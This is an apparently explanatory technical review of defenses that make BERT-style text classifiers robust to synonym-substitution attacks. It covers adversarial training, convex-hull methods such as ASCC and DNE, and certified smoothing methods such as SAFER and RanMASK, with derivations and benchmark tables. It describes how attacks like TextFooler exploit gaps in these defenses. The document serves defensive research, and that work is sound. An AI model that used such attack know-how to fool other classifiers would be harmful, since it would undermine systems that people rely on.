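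They suggest that adversarial training explores the space of embeddings. With few steps, training covers only a small region around each text, which leaves the model unprepared for a strong attack. With too many, the shifted texts no longer resemble the originals, and learning from them harms the model. This explanation fits the rise and fall of both curves, but it doesn't explain why FreeLB++ needs three times as many steps as PGD-K++, since both methods can move the same distance in the same number of steps.

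*Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a small step raises the loss by approximately the gradient times the step. In the two-dimensional example, this is 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. After K steps, the loss is approximately the clean loss plus K such increases.

PGD-K trains on the loss at the end of this path, so every increase counts in full. FreeLB averages the loss along the path, so later increases count for less. With three steps, FreeLB gives the increases weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, for a total of 2, compared with 3 for PGD-K. With K steps, the total is K for PGD-K and (K + 1)/2 for FreeLB. By this count, FreeLB would need 19 steps to give the increases as much weight as PGD-K does with 10. This difference in weighting accounts for much of the gap, but not all of it.

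Another experiment shows that the number of steps matters as well as the length of the shift. Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained BERT with PGD in six settings, from two steps of 0.2 to seven of about 0.057, keeping the maximum distance at 0.4. Accuracy under attack was highest with five or six steps. Several short steps can follow changes in the gradient better than two long ones. The researchers suspect that too many steps make the model overfit, meaning that it learns to resist shifts in its training texts but not in new ones.

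They also found that robustness conflicted with clean accuracy. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, longer steps made BERT more robust but less accurate on unaltered text, and training failed when the steps were too long. With steps of 0.04, PGD raised accuracy under TextFooler from 8.1% to 13.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 89.1%. FreeLB kept clean accuracy at 92.2% but raised accuracy under attack only to 10.0%. The small gains in clean accuracy on AG News may therefore not carry over to other datasets.

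### Why might these shifts help against real substitutions?

Every one-for-one word substitution shifts a word vector, although a shifted vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. Replacing "dull" with "dreary" adds the difference between their two vectors at that position and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues therefore argue that an attacker who can shift vectors freely is strictly stronger than one who can only replace words. A model that withstood every shift up to some length would also withstand every substitution within that distance.

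This argument only works if the substitutes' vectors are close enough to the originals. When an attacker changes n words and moves each vector by a distance d, the total shift has length d√n. The benchmark allows up to 13 changed words in an average AG News item, so at that limit each substitute's vector must lie within about 0.26 of the original to keep the total length to 0.95. With a bound of 0.01, the distance would have to be less than 0.003, and two different words hardly ever have vectors that close together.

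Closeness also depends on the embedding. Two words that are neighbors in TextFooler's counter-fitted embeddings may be further apart in BERT's own. Wang and colleagues define an adversarial text as one whose new word vectors all lie within a distance ε of the originals, which assumes that words close in one embedding are also close in the other. BERT also splits rarer words into pieces with separate vectors. If it splits the substitute into more pieces than the original, no shift of the original vectors can reproduce the change.

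Training on shifts could still help with substitutions outside the region it covers. If a substitution moves a word's vector only a short distance, the loss changes by at most about that distance times the length of the gradient. PGD searches for the shift that comes closest to this maximum. Training the model to keep its loss low under that shift should make the gradient smaller, which reduces the effect of small moves in every direction, whether or not they lead to a real word.

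In the two-dimensional example, a substitute that moves the vector by (0.05, 0.02) raises the loss by about 0.23. If training halves the gradient to (1.5, 2), the increase also halves. The approximation becomes less reliable as the distance grows, so it isn't enough to show that a model will resist a particular synonym.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues measured the first part of this effect. For texts that all their models classified correctly, they used 2,000 steps to search for the nearby embedding shift that increased the loss most, without substituting real words. On MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, the median increase was 0.0102 for the ordinary model and 0.0036 for the one trained with FreeLB. FreeLB also gave the smallest increase on the two other datasets they tested. PGD did not always help. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English,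 the increase was about twenty times larger with PGD than for the ordinary model.

The norm-bound experiment involved real words, and its results under TextFooler support the idea that longer shifts give more protection. BERT-Attack might be harder to stop this way because it chooses words that fit the context, which need not be close in meaning to the originals. That would explain why removing the bound did not improve FreeLB under BERT-Attack. But it improved PGD-K by almost 14 points, so distance in the embedding can't be the full explanation.

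### How the attack budget affects the gains

In the original test of TA-VAT, Li and Qiu attacked their model on IMDB using TextFooler, with no cap on the share of words it could change. Accuracy under attack was 15.8%, compared with 13.6% for ordinary BERT, but the attack had to change an average of 17.3% of the words, compared with 6.1% for ordinary BERT. Under the 2021 benchmark's 10% cap, TA-VAT kept 28.2% accuracy and ordinary BERT kept 10.3%. A defense that forces the attacker to change more words can therefore look much stronger under a cap than without one.

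Li and Qiu report 1,134 queries for ordinary BERT, the same figure that Jin and colleagues had published for TextFooler. Li and Qiu probably copied this baseline, so the two models they compare may differ in more than the defense.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* also found mostly small gains when TextFooler ran with *TextAttack*'s default settings. On short film reviews from SST-2, BERT's accuracy under attack was 6.6% with ordinary training, 8.7% with PGD, 8.6% with FreeLB and 10.7% with TA-VAT. All three defenses used five steps of 0.03 and a norm bound of 1. Even with the random start, their shifts could not exceed about 0.2, so the bound had no effect. Removing the bound is evidently not enough to produce large gains in every setting, although this test used five steps rather than the 30 of FreeLB++.

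The benchmark attributes the limited success of these defenses partly to embedding shifts that don't represent real adversarial text. It also cites work suggesting that some models resist greedy attacks only because their scores hardly change when the attacker changes a word. Testing whether FreeLB++ benefits from this effect requires attacks that don't depend on those scores in the same way, including gradient-based attacks.

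### Later variants

Zhu, Liu and colleagues developed a variant that learns how much weight to give the shift from each step. On SST-2, it raised FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler from 10.0% to 15.7% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. On AG News, under the same attack, it left FreeLB's accuracy almost unchanged and reduced TA-VAT's from 39.7% to 37.3%. The researchers suggest that longer texts benefit less because they give attackers more words to replace.

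*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) introduces CreAT, which instead searches for the shifts that most disturb the vectors BERT computes after combining each word with its context. The paper reports that CreAT is less sensitive than ordinary adversarial training to the number and length of the steps, which would make those settings easier to choose.

FreeLB was still in use in 2026, when *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) added it to a system for judging logical arguments to make the system less sensitive to irrelevant premises and grammatical noise. With FreeLB, the smaller of the system's two models scored 57.53, the same as with a method that trains for consistent predictions and needs less computation. The developers dropped FreeLB from the larger model because of the computation it required.

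## What is gained by training on each word's synonyms?

FreeLB and similar methods use no information about where a word's substitutes lie. A defender with a list of synonyms can instead train on the region those synonyms span. Two of the eleven defenses in the 2021 benchmark, ASCC and DNE, do this. Both did very well in their developers' own tests, where the attacker and defender used the same synonym list. When the benchmark gave the attacker a different list, they lost more than half of their protection against TextFooler.

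### From a ball to a convex hull

Suppose that word vectors have only two numbers, and that "dull" lies at (0, 0), "boring" at (4, 2) and "dreary" at (2, 4). The convex hull of these points is the triangle with the three words at its corners. Every point in the triangle is a weighted average of the three vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for example, give

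0.2 × (0, 0) + 0.5 × (4, 2) + 0.3 × (2, 4) = (2.6, 2.2).

Other shapes that contain all three words are much larger:

| Region | Area |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 6 |
| Smallest box with sides parallel to the axes | 16 |
| Smallest circle | 17.5 |
| Smallest circle centered on "dull" | 62.8 |

The last circle is the two-dimensional version of the ball that a norm bound defines around a word. It includes (−2, −1), which lies in exactly the opposite direction from "boring". The box includes the corner (4, 0), which isn't a mixture of the three words either, though boxes make guarantees easier to compute.

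Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, argue that the convex hull is the best region to train on. It is the smallest convex region that contains every listed substitute, and a gradient search can move through it continuously. When they projected real word vectors into two dimensions, the hull had on average 29.2% of the area of the smallest box and 8.4% of the area of the smallest ball.

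The hull is even smaller by comparison in higher dimensions. A word and eight substitutes make nine points, so their hull has at most eight dimensions. In a 300-dimensional space, a common size for word vectors, it has no volume, just as a triangle has no volume in three-dimensional space.

Most points in the hull still correspond to no word. An attacker can use only the corners, so a model that is correct throughout the hull is robust to more inputs than it needs to be. But training tries only some of the points, and a model that is correct at those may still fail at a corner.

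### How ASCC trains

ASCC, short for Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination, searches each word's hull for the mixture that most disturbs the model. If word i has T listed substitutes, counting the word itself, its altered vector is

v̂_i = Σ_j w_ij · v(s_ij), where w_ij = exp(u_ij) / Σ_k exp(u_ik).

Here s_ij is the j-th substitute, v(s_ij) is its vector, and both sums run over the T substitutes. The numbers u_ij can take any value, and the formula turns them into positive weights that add up to one. A gradient search over u therefore cannot leave the hull, so ASCC doesn't need the projection step that PGD uses.

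The most disturbing mixture may be an even blend that resembles no real word. ASCC discourages such blends by penalizing the entropy of the weights,

H(w_i) = −Σ_j w_ij log w_ij.

Entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when the weights are equal. With three words, equal weights give an entropy of 1.10, while weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.39. The penalty, which Dong and colleagues call the sparsity term, therefore moves the search toward the corners of the hull, where the real words are.

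The full training objective for a text of L words is

min_(θ,φ) E [ max_u { −log p(y | v(x)) + β · KL( p(·|v(x)) ‖ p(·|v̂(x)) ) − (α/L) Σ_i H(w_i) } ].

The word vectors have parameters φ, and the rest of the model has parameters θ. The first term is the ordinary loss on the original text. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the altered text differ from those for the original. Dong and colleagues set α to 10 and β to 4. Training alternates between two steps:

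1. Hold the model fixed and take ten gradient steps on u, to make the KL divergence large and the entropy small. The first term doesn't depend on u.
2. Hold u fixed and update the model and the word vectors to reduce the first two terms. At this stage the entropy is a constant.

Suppose the model gives the correct label "negative" a probability of 0.9 on an original review and 0.6 on the altered one. The ordinary loss is about 0.11 and the KL divergence is about 0.23. The total loss is then 0.11 + 4 × 0.23, or about 1.0, most of which comes from the difference between the two predictions.

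The sparsity term clearly improved accuracy under attack on IMDB. With a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in short runs of words, accuracy under PWWS was 61.6% without the term and 75.7% with α at 10. Under the genetic attack, it rose from 75.1% to 78.2%. Raising α to 15 further increased accuracy under PWWS but reduced it under the genetic attack.

Each altered vector is a mixture of synonym vectors, so every update changes the vectors of all the synonyms in it. To test how much the vectors themselves protect a classifier, Dong and colleagues froze the ones ASCC had trained and used them in a normally trained LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. It scored 73.4% under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% with standard GloVe vectors. Much of what ASCC learns therefore seems to be a new arrangement of the word vectors, probably with synonyms closer together.

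### How DNE samples, trains and predicts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (DNE), also train on mixtures of synonyms. However, DNE starts from random mixtures and mixes synonyms at random again when it classifies a new text.

The random weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of non-negative numbers that add up to one. Each word in the mixture has a parameter, and the word's average weight is that parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. The size of the parameters also matters. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, describes how parameters near zero select a single word and very large ones give the plain average of all the vectors.

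During training, DNE also mixes in synonyms of synonyms. If an attacker replaces "dull" with "dreary", the classifier will sample around "dreary", whose synonyms may include "bleak" even though the list for "dull" does not. Training on "dull" must therefore cover "bleak". DNE gives these second-hop neighbors a parameter of 0.5 instead of 1 to limit the loss of clean accuracy. If "dull", "boring" and "dreary" each have a parameter of 1 and two second-hop neighbors each have 0.5, the first three get an average weight of 25% each and the other two get 12.5%.

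DNE takes three gradient steps on each random mixture's weights, each lowering the probability of the correct label. It trains on the mixtures from every step, much as FreeLB trains on its intermediate shifts. Zhou and colleagues write that training on the worst points guarantees, with high probability, that the model is robust throughout the hull. They acknowledge, however, that DNE provides no certified bound, and three gradient steps can miss the worst point.

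To classify a text, DNE makes 16 copies and, in each one, replaces every word's vector with a random mixture of the vectors for that word and its direct synonyms. It then averages the predicted probabilities, giving more weight to confident predictions. With two labels, a copy's weight is the cube of the gap between their probabilities. A copy with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a weight of 0.8³ = 0.512, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 gets 0.001. The 2021 benchmark replaced this scheme with a plain average of raw scores.

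Zhou and colleagues removed one component of DNE at a time and measured the change in accuracy on IMDB, using a CNN:

| Version | Clean | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNE | 86.2% | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| Without second-hop neighbors | −0.1 | −14.2 | −45.0 |
| Without gradient steps | +1.6 | −7.8 | −34.6 |
| Updating only the original word's vector | 0.0 | −4.2 | −12.8 |
| One copy at test time | −0.4 | −1.8 | −9.4 |

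Random mixing alone gives little protection against a strong search. Accuracy under the genetic attack fell to 17.0% when second-hop neighbors and gradient steps were both removed. Mixing still adds some protection when combined with the other components. Accuracy under the same attack was 54.6% when training kept the gradient steps but started from a single randomly chosen neighbor instead of a mixture.

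### Mapping synonyms to one code

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), which replaces synonyms with a shared code before the text reaches the classifier. SEM goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least. For each word without a code, it looks up at most ten neighbors within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted embeddings. The word takes the code of its closest neighbor that already has one, or becomes its own code if none does, and then passes this code to its remaining neighbors. If "dull" and "dreary" both become "boring", swapping them doesn't change the classifier's input. On IMDB, BERT with SEM scored 89.5% on clean text and 89.3% under each of three attacks, which used the same source of synonyms as the defense. A CNN with SEM fell from 86.8% to 71.1%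 under PWWS. Two close synonyms can still get different codes, and an attacker can exploit this by swapping one for the other.

Merging all linked synonyms removes those boundaries but also joins words that are related only through a chain of synonyms. Dong and colleagues tried this on IMDB and got 71.3% accuracy both with and without an attack. Wang and colleagues argue that losing distinctions between words matters little, because replacing a random 10% of words in AG News texts with arbitrary ones lowered a CNN's accuracy by only 2.4%. This is weak evidence about sentiment classification, where a review's label may depend on a few words that random replacement would usually miss.

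### The gains claimed for ASCC and DNE

Both sets of developers tested LSTMs on IMDB against the genetic attack and PWWS. In the results below, a language model screened the genetic attack's substitutes. Box training is an earlier method that trains on the box around each word's synonyms.

| Training | Tested by | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Dong and colleagues | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
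| Ball around each word | Dong and colleagues | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Box training | Dong and colleagues | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| ASCC | Dong and colleagues | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| Ordinary | Zhou and colleagues | 89.6% | 14.6% | 2.5% |
| Box training | Zhou and colleagues | 76.8% | 64.7% | 72.2% |
| DNE | Zhou and colleagues | 87.5% | 84.3% | 84.0% |

Box training scored 59.6% under PWWS in one paper and 72.2% in the other, so DNE's seven-point lead over ASCC under that attack may come from differences in testing. The gap between ball and hull training is far too large to explain this way. However, Dong and colleagues tried balls only up to a radius of 1, and larger ones might have done better, since FreeLB later improved when its norm bound was removed.

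BERT gained too. On IMDB, ASCC raised its accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. On SNLI sentence pairs, DNE raised accuracy under the unscreened genetic attack from 19.9% to 62.7% and kept clean accuracy at about 90%.

In all these tests, the defenders trained on the same list of substitutes that the attackers used. The list came from Alzantot and colleagues' work on the genetic attack and, according to Zhou and colleagues, starts from each word's eight nearest neighbors. The tests therefore measure how well each method learns to resist a short list of substitutes it has already seen.

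In one test, Zhou and colleagues trained CNNs and LSTMs on the usual synonyms but attacked them with TextFooler, which generated its own list. On AG News, DNE's average accuracy was 30.6 points higher than that of training on attacked texts, and on IMDB it was 13.4 points higher. But both lists came from counter-fitted embeddings, so they probably had many words in common.

### What happens when the lists differ

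Li and colleagues tested the effect of the synonym list directly by training BERT on AG News with ASCC, DNE and SAFER, which classifies many copies of a text with randomly substituted synonyms. They trained each defense once with the attacker's list and once with their own.

| Defense | Clean, attacker's list | Clean, own list | TextFooler, attacker's list | TextFooler, own list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
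| SAFER | 93.8% | 94.3% | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 93.4% | 93.9% | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 91.4% | 92.3% | 39.0% | 28.2% |

Undefended BERT scores 19.1% under the same attack. Without the attacker's synonym list, DNE's gain over that baseline falls from 25.8 points to 9.6, ASCC's from 19.9 to 9.1, and SAFER's from 27.5 to 12.7. In a separate experiment, FreeLB with its norm bound removed used no synonym list and reached 45.8%, about the same as DNE with the attacker's list.

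One of these figures may be slightly off. The attack success rate listed for DNE with the attacker's list is 54.0%, which would mean the model labeled 97.6% of the texts correctly before the attack. If the success rate is right, accuracy under attack was closer to 43%, but the drop is still about 14 points.

Results were similar under TextBugger. Without the attacker's list, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 41.2% for SAFER, from 42.2% to 28.2% for DNE and from 44.2% to 37.0% for ASCC. That left DNE less than five points above undefended BERT.

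For words that appear in both lists, the attackers' list includes 73% of the defenders' synonyms, but the defenders' list can still miss most of the attackers' synonyms. If a defender lists eight synonyms for a word and the attacker lists 50, a 73% overlap means the defender has prepared for about six of the 50.

The hull's thinness may make this worse, because the vector of an unlisted synonym will almost always lie outside the hull, even if it is close to the listed ones. A ball wastes most of its space, but it extends in every direction and can include substitutes that the defender never thought of. The model may still classify a nearby unlisted synonym correctly, but hull training doesn't test the model there.

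The experiment changed both the content and the quality of the defender's synonym list. The defender's own list came from plain GloVe embeddings, which often place antonyms close together. A real defender could use the attacker's counter-fitted embeddings, which are public, and would then probably share more synonyms with the attacker. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the mismatch between the two lists and the lower quality of the defender's list.

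### Should a defense depend on a list?

Li and colleagues recommend that future studies keep the attacker's synonyms hidden from the defender. An attacker can use a different synonym dictionary or, as BERT-Attack does, generate substitutes from the context. An attacker who learns which synonym list a defender used can also look for words outside it.

A longer synonym list would cover more attacks but can make the classifier less accurate. In one of the IMDB experiments by Zhou and colleagues, raising the weight of second-hop neighbors from 0.02 to 0.5 times that of direct ones improved accuracy under the genetic attack from 75.6% to 78.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.6% to 81.6%. SEM's accuracy under attack peaked at a distance limit of 0.5 and declined beyond it, as the clusters took in words that weren't synonyms. Most of a word's 30 nearest neighbors in the counter-fitted embeddings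 aren't synonyms, so a defender who keeps adding neighbors will eventually train the classifier to ignore differences in meaning.

A classifier shouldn't resist every word replacement, because some replacements change the correct label. A defender has to decide which ones should leave the prediction unchanged, and a synonym list makes that decision explicit. The list specifies which replacements to train on and which ones a proof of robustness must cover. In some applications, the defender also has a reason to choose the list that doesn't depend on predicting an attacker's vocabulary. For example, a company may want its classifier to treat "film" and "movie" the same.

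Tests in which the defense and the attacker share a synonym list check whether training reached its target, while tests in which the attacker's list is hidden measure how far the protection extends beyond it. ASCC and DNE fall short on both. Even with the attacker's list, DNE misclassified more than half of the AG News texts under TextFooler. The larger number of substitutes may partly explain this, since an attacker who changes 13 given words has about 22 billion times as many combinations with 50 substitutes per word as with eight. BERT also splits rarer words into pieces, which makes it harder to represent each synonym as a single vector.

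## How does randomized smoothing defend a classifier, and what does voting add?

Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the answers. An attacker's few chosen words then have less influence, because the random changes replace or hide them in many of the copies. ASCC and DNE also train a model to resist substitutions, but only smoothing can prove that the model will resist a particular one. Two of the eleven defenses in the 2021 benchmark use smoothing. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms, and RanMASK hides random words.

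### How SAFER classifies a text

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives each word two sets. The synonym set contains the words an attacker may use, meaning those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word in counter-fitted GloVe embeddings. The perturbation set contains the words from which the defender draws random replacements. To build it, *SAFER* follows chains of synonyms outward from the word and keeps the 100 closest words it reaches, or all of them if there are fewer.

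To classify a text, SAFER takes four steps:

1. Replace every word with a random member of its perturbation set, each member being equally likely. The set includes the word itself, so some words stay the same.
2. Repeat this to produce many copies.
3. Classify each copy.
4. Count the labels and answer with the most common one.

Ye and colleagues also train the classifier on randomly altered texts so that it can handle the altered copies. SAFER swaps whole words instead of mixing their vectors as DNE does, and it uses only the classifier's output labels, so it works with any text classifier, including BERT.

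### The certificate

The proof compares the copies of the original text with the copies of an attacked version. If an attacker replaces "dull" with "dreary", SAFER draws random replacements from the perturbation set of "dreary" rather than that of "dull". If each set has 100 words and they share 90, then 90% of the copies of either text have a shared word in that position, and each shared word is equally likely in both. The attack can therefore affect at most 10% of the copies.

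For word i, let S_i be the synonym set and P_i the perturbation set, and let P_s be the perturbation set of a synonym s. The smallest overlap that an attacker can cause is

q_i = min_(s ∈ S_i) |P_i ∩ P_s| / |P_i|.

SAFER replaces each word independently, so the overlaps multiply. If the attacker may change R words, the vote share of any label can change by at most

Q = 1 − q_1 × q_2 × … × q_R,

where the product runs over the R words with the smallest overlaps. Write g(x, y) for the share of copies that get the correct label y, and g(x, y_B) for the share that get the most common wrong label. An attack can lower the first by at most Q and raise the second by at most Q, so no permitted substitution can change the answer if

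g(x, y) − g(x, y_B) − 2Q > 0.

In the review "The plot was dull and the acting terrible", suppose the attacker may change the four words "plot", "dull", "acting" and "terrible", and that their smallest overlaps are 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.92. The product is 0.771, so Q is 0.229. If 94% of the copies get "negative" and 6% get "positive", the condition gives

0.94 − 0.06 − 2 × 0.229 = 0.42,

and the review is certified against all 255 altered versions, without anyone having to test them. With a vote of 70% to 30%, the result is −0.06. The classifier still gives the right answer, but SAFER can't certify it.

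There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so Ye and colleagues estimate the vote shares from 5,000 random copies and subtract a margin for sampling error. With two labels and a 1% chance of a wrong certificate, the margin is about 0.046, which leaves 0.38 in the first case. They also prove that no better bound can be derived from the vote shares alone.

### Why long texts don't rule out a certificate

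Ye and colleagues certified most IMDB reviews with no limit on how many words the attacker could change, although multiplying overlaps makes long texts harder to certify. If every word had an overlap of 0.99, a text with more than 68 changeable words would have a Q above one half, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough to certify it.

If a chain of synonyms connects fewer than 100 words, SAFER gives every word in the group the whole group as its perturbation set. Any two words in the group then have an overlap of exactly 1, so swapping one for the other has no effect on the vote shares. Only words in larger groups lower the product of the overlaps. SAFER therefore partly resembles the Synonym Encoding Method, which gives synonyms a shared code, but SAFER samples from the group instead of choosing one word to represent it.

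Larger perturbation sets overlap more but also introduce words that are further from the original. Ye and colleagues measured this trade-off on IMDB with a CNN:

| Maximum size of perturbation set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With sets of up to 1,000 words, almost every correct answer is certified, but the classifier loses much of its ability to distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

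SAFER reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB with BERT, but only 24.9% with a CNN on Amazon product reviews, which have five possible labels. Two earlier methods that compute guarantees through the network's layers did worse, at 14.0% and 12.4%.

Ye and colleagues also report that TextFooler reduces an undefended BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 20.1%, and they conclude that SAFER's accuracy under attack must be at least 87.35%. This follows only if every word the attacker substitutes is in SAFER's synonym sets, but TextFooler's code accepts words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while SAFER's minimum is 0.8. In the 2021 benchmark, where attacker and defender used different lists, SAFER's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 39.5%. The benchmark also used only 16 copies per review and averaged the classifier's raw scores, whereas the proof applies to votes, so this result doesn't contradict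 the 87.35% bound.

### Hiding words instead of replacing them

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced RanMASK to avoid this dependence on a list. It replaces a random share of the words in each copy with a blank. BERT and its relative RoBERTa were first trained to predict words hidden in the same way, so they can often classify a text from the words that remain. The defender trains the classifier further on texts with hidden words, then takes a vote over its predictions on many copies.

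If h is the number of words in the text, k the number left visible and d the number the attacker has altered, the chance that a copy shows none of the altered words is

C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 90% masking, an average AG News item of 44 words keeps 4 visible. If the attacker has altered 5 words, the 4 visible ones must all come from the other 39:

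C(39, 4) / C(44, 4) = 82,251 / 135,751 ≈ 0.61.

In about 61% of the copies, the attacker's changes are invisible, and the classifier receives exactly what it would have received from the original text. Only the other 39% can differ. Write Δ for this share, and β for the proportion of those copies that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. At worst, the attack turns all of these correct votes into wrong ones. The correct label's vote share p therefore falls by at most βΔ, and the answer cannot change if

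p − βΔ > 0.5.

As in SAFER, p is a cautious estimate from a sample, here 5,000 copies at 95% confidence. In the worst case, β is 1, and p must exceed 0.5 + 0.39, or about 89%. In the journal version of the work, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead approximate β by p. The condition becomes p × 0.61 > 0.5, which requires a vote share of only about 83%. With either value of β, RanMASK could certify at most 6 altered words in this example, because with 7, more than half of the copies would leave at least one of them unmasked.

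Approximating β with p weakens the guarantee. Zeng and colleagues justify the approximation by averaging β over randomly chosen positions, but an attacker will choose the words that matter most. Copies that show those words are probably easier to label correctly, so β may be higher than p.

If p is 0.85, the approximate condition gives 0.85 × 0.61 ≈ 0.52, and the text gets a certificate. But if all the copies that show an altered word were originally labeled correctly, a successful attack on them would reduce the vote share to 0.85 − 0.39 = 0.46. Setting β to 1 would make the certificate hold for any choice of words, but fewer texts would get one.

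### What RanMASK can certify

The main measure in the journal version is the median certified robustness, the largest number of altered words for which RanMASK can certify at least half of the texts. With RoBERTa as the classifier, the results were:

| Dataset | Words hidden | Clean accuracy | Altered words certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| AG News | 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| AG News | 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
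| AG News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| AG News | 95% | 85.8% | 5 |
| SST-2 | 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
| SST-2 | 70% | 83.3% | 2 |
| SST-2 | 90% | 49.6% | None |

A classifier can still identify the topic of a heavily masked news item because many words indicate it, but the sentiment of a short review may depend on a single word. If that word is "love" and RanMASK hides it in more than half of the copies, most of the votes come from copies with no useful evidence. At 90% masking, the classifier could not learn the task on SST-2.

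Five words is far fewer than the 13 that the benchmark lets an attacker change in an average AG News item. If 13 words were altered and each copy left 4 words visible, only 23% of the copies would show none of the changes, so the certificate can't cover attacks that change all the words the benchmark allows.

On the other hand, the certificate covers every possible replacement, including misspellings and words that no synonym list contains. A classifier shouldn't resist all of these. Replacing "dull" with "brilliant" and "terrible" with "superb" would make the example review positive, but a certificate for any two altered words would guarantee that the classifier still labeled it negative. Zeng and colleagues define adversarial texts as those that keep their meaning, but the proof doesn't use that restriction. For sentiment, a large certificate may therefore indicate that the classifier is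 ignoring important words.

### RanMASK under attack

Zeng and colleagues also attacked RoBERTa with TextFooler. They used 100 copies per text and tried both ways of combining the answers:

| Dataset | Words hidden | No defense | FreeLB | RanMASK, averaging | RanMASK, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90% | 15.8% | 24.6% | 42.7% | 55.1% |
| SST-2 | 30% | 5.4% | 13.9% | 8.9% | 12.9% |
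| IMDB | 30% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 23.5% | 18.0% |
| SNLI | 15% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 10.8% | 21.5% |

RanMASK's advantage is large on AG News but disappears on SST-2, where FreeLB does slightly better. To improve the SST-2 result, Zeng and colleagues used a language model to choose which words to hide. The more probable a word is in its context, the less likely an attacker put it there, so RanMASK hides it less often. This raised accuracy with voting from 12.9% to 23.4%, although clean accuracy fell by about two points. Their formal certificate assumes every word is equally likely to be hidden, so it doesn't apply to this version.

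On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler also rose with text length, from 30.4% for items of 11 to 20 words to 66.3% for items of more than 50. A longer news item contains more words about its topic, so some are likely to remain visible. Zeng and colleagues found no such trend on SST-2, where longer reviews don't contain many more words that express sentiment.

The loss in clean accuracy depends on the masking rate. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) retrained RanMASK on AG News with 30% masking instead of 90%, to match the clean accuracy of the paper's own defense. It concludes that RanMASK loses more clean accuracy than other methods and needs a carefully tuned masking rate to do well under attack.

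### Text-CRS and later smoothing methods

SAFER treats every word in a perturbation set as equally likely, although some are much closer to the original than others. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, give closer synonyms a higher probability. For "good", the method chooses "excellent" more often than "admirable". It ranks each word's synonyms by closeness, and the certificate limits the sum of the ranks that an attacker uses. This limit, or radius, is

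max{ log(p_A / p_B) / (2ε), −log(1 − p_A + p_B) / ε }.

Here p_A is a lower bound on the winning label's vote share, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and ε is 5 divided by the number of synonyms per word. With 250 synonyms, ε is 0.02. If p_A is 0.95 and p_B is 0.05, the two expressions give about 74 and 115, so the radius is 115. The attacker could replace 11 words with their tenth-closest synonyms, for a total of 110, without changing the label. Replacing three words with their fiftieth-closest synonyms would total 150, which the certificate doesn't cover.

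Text-CRS also provides certificates for three other kinds of attack. It randomly shuffles words to protect against reordering, blanks out random words to protect against deletion, and adds random noise to the word vectors to protect against insertion.

Zhang and colleagues compared certified accuracy for substitutions with SAFER and with CISS, which adds noise to word vectors. For each dataset, they used 500 texts and 100,000 copies of each text. With BERT, the results at the lowest and highest noise levels were:

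| Dataset | Noise | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Low | 92.0% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| AG News | High | 87.2% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| IMDB | Low | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | High | 75.8% | 84.0% | 78.8% |

CISS is ahead of Text-CRS on IMDB at the highest noise level, and SAFER is ahead by 0.2 points in one test with an LSTM on Amazon reviews, although Zhang and colleagues write that Text-CRS is more accurate in all settings. With 500 texts, leads of one or two points could easily be due to chance. These scores are also reported without a minimum radius, and separate results show that certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows. A score of 92.8% therefore doesn't mean that Text-CRS can certify 92.8% of news items against 13 changed words.

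They then tested all three defenses on texts that five attacks had altered to fool undefended models. On the texts TextFooler altered, certified accuracy averaged 88.0% for Text-CRS, 86.5% for SAFER and 57.5% for CISS. As in InfoBERT's original test, they did not run the attacks against the defended models, so these figures can't be compared with the benchmark's accuracy under attack.

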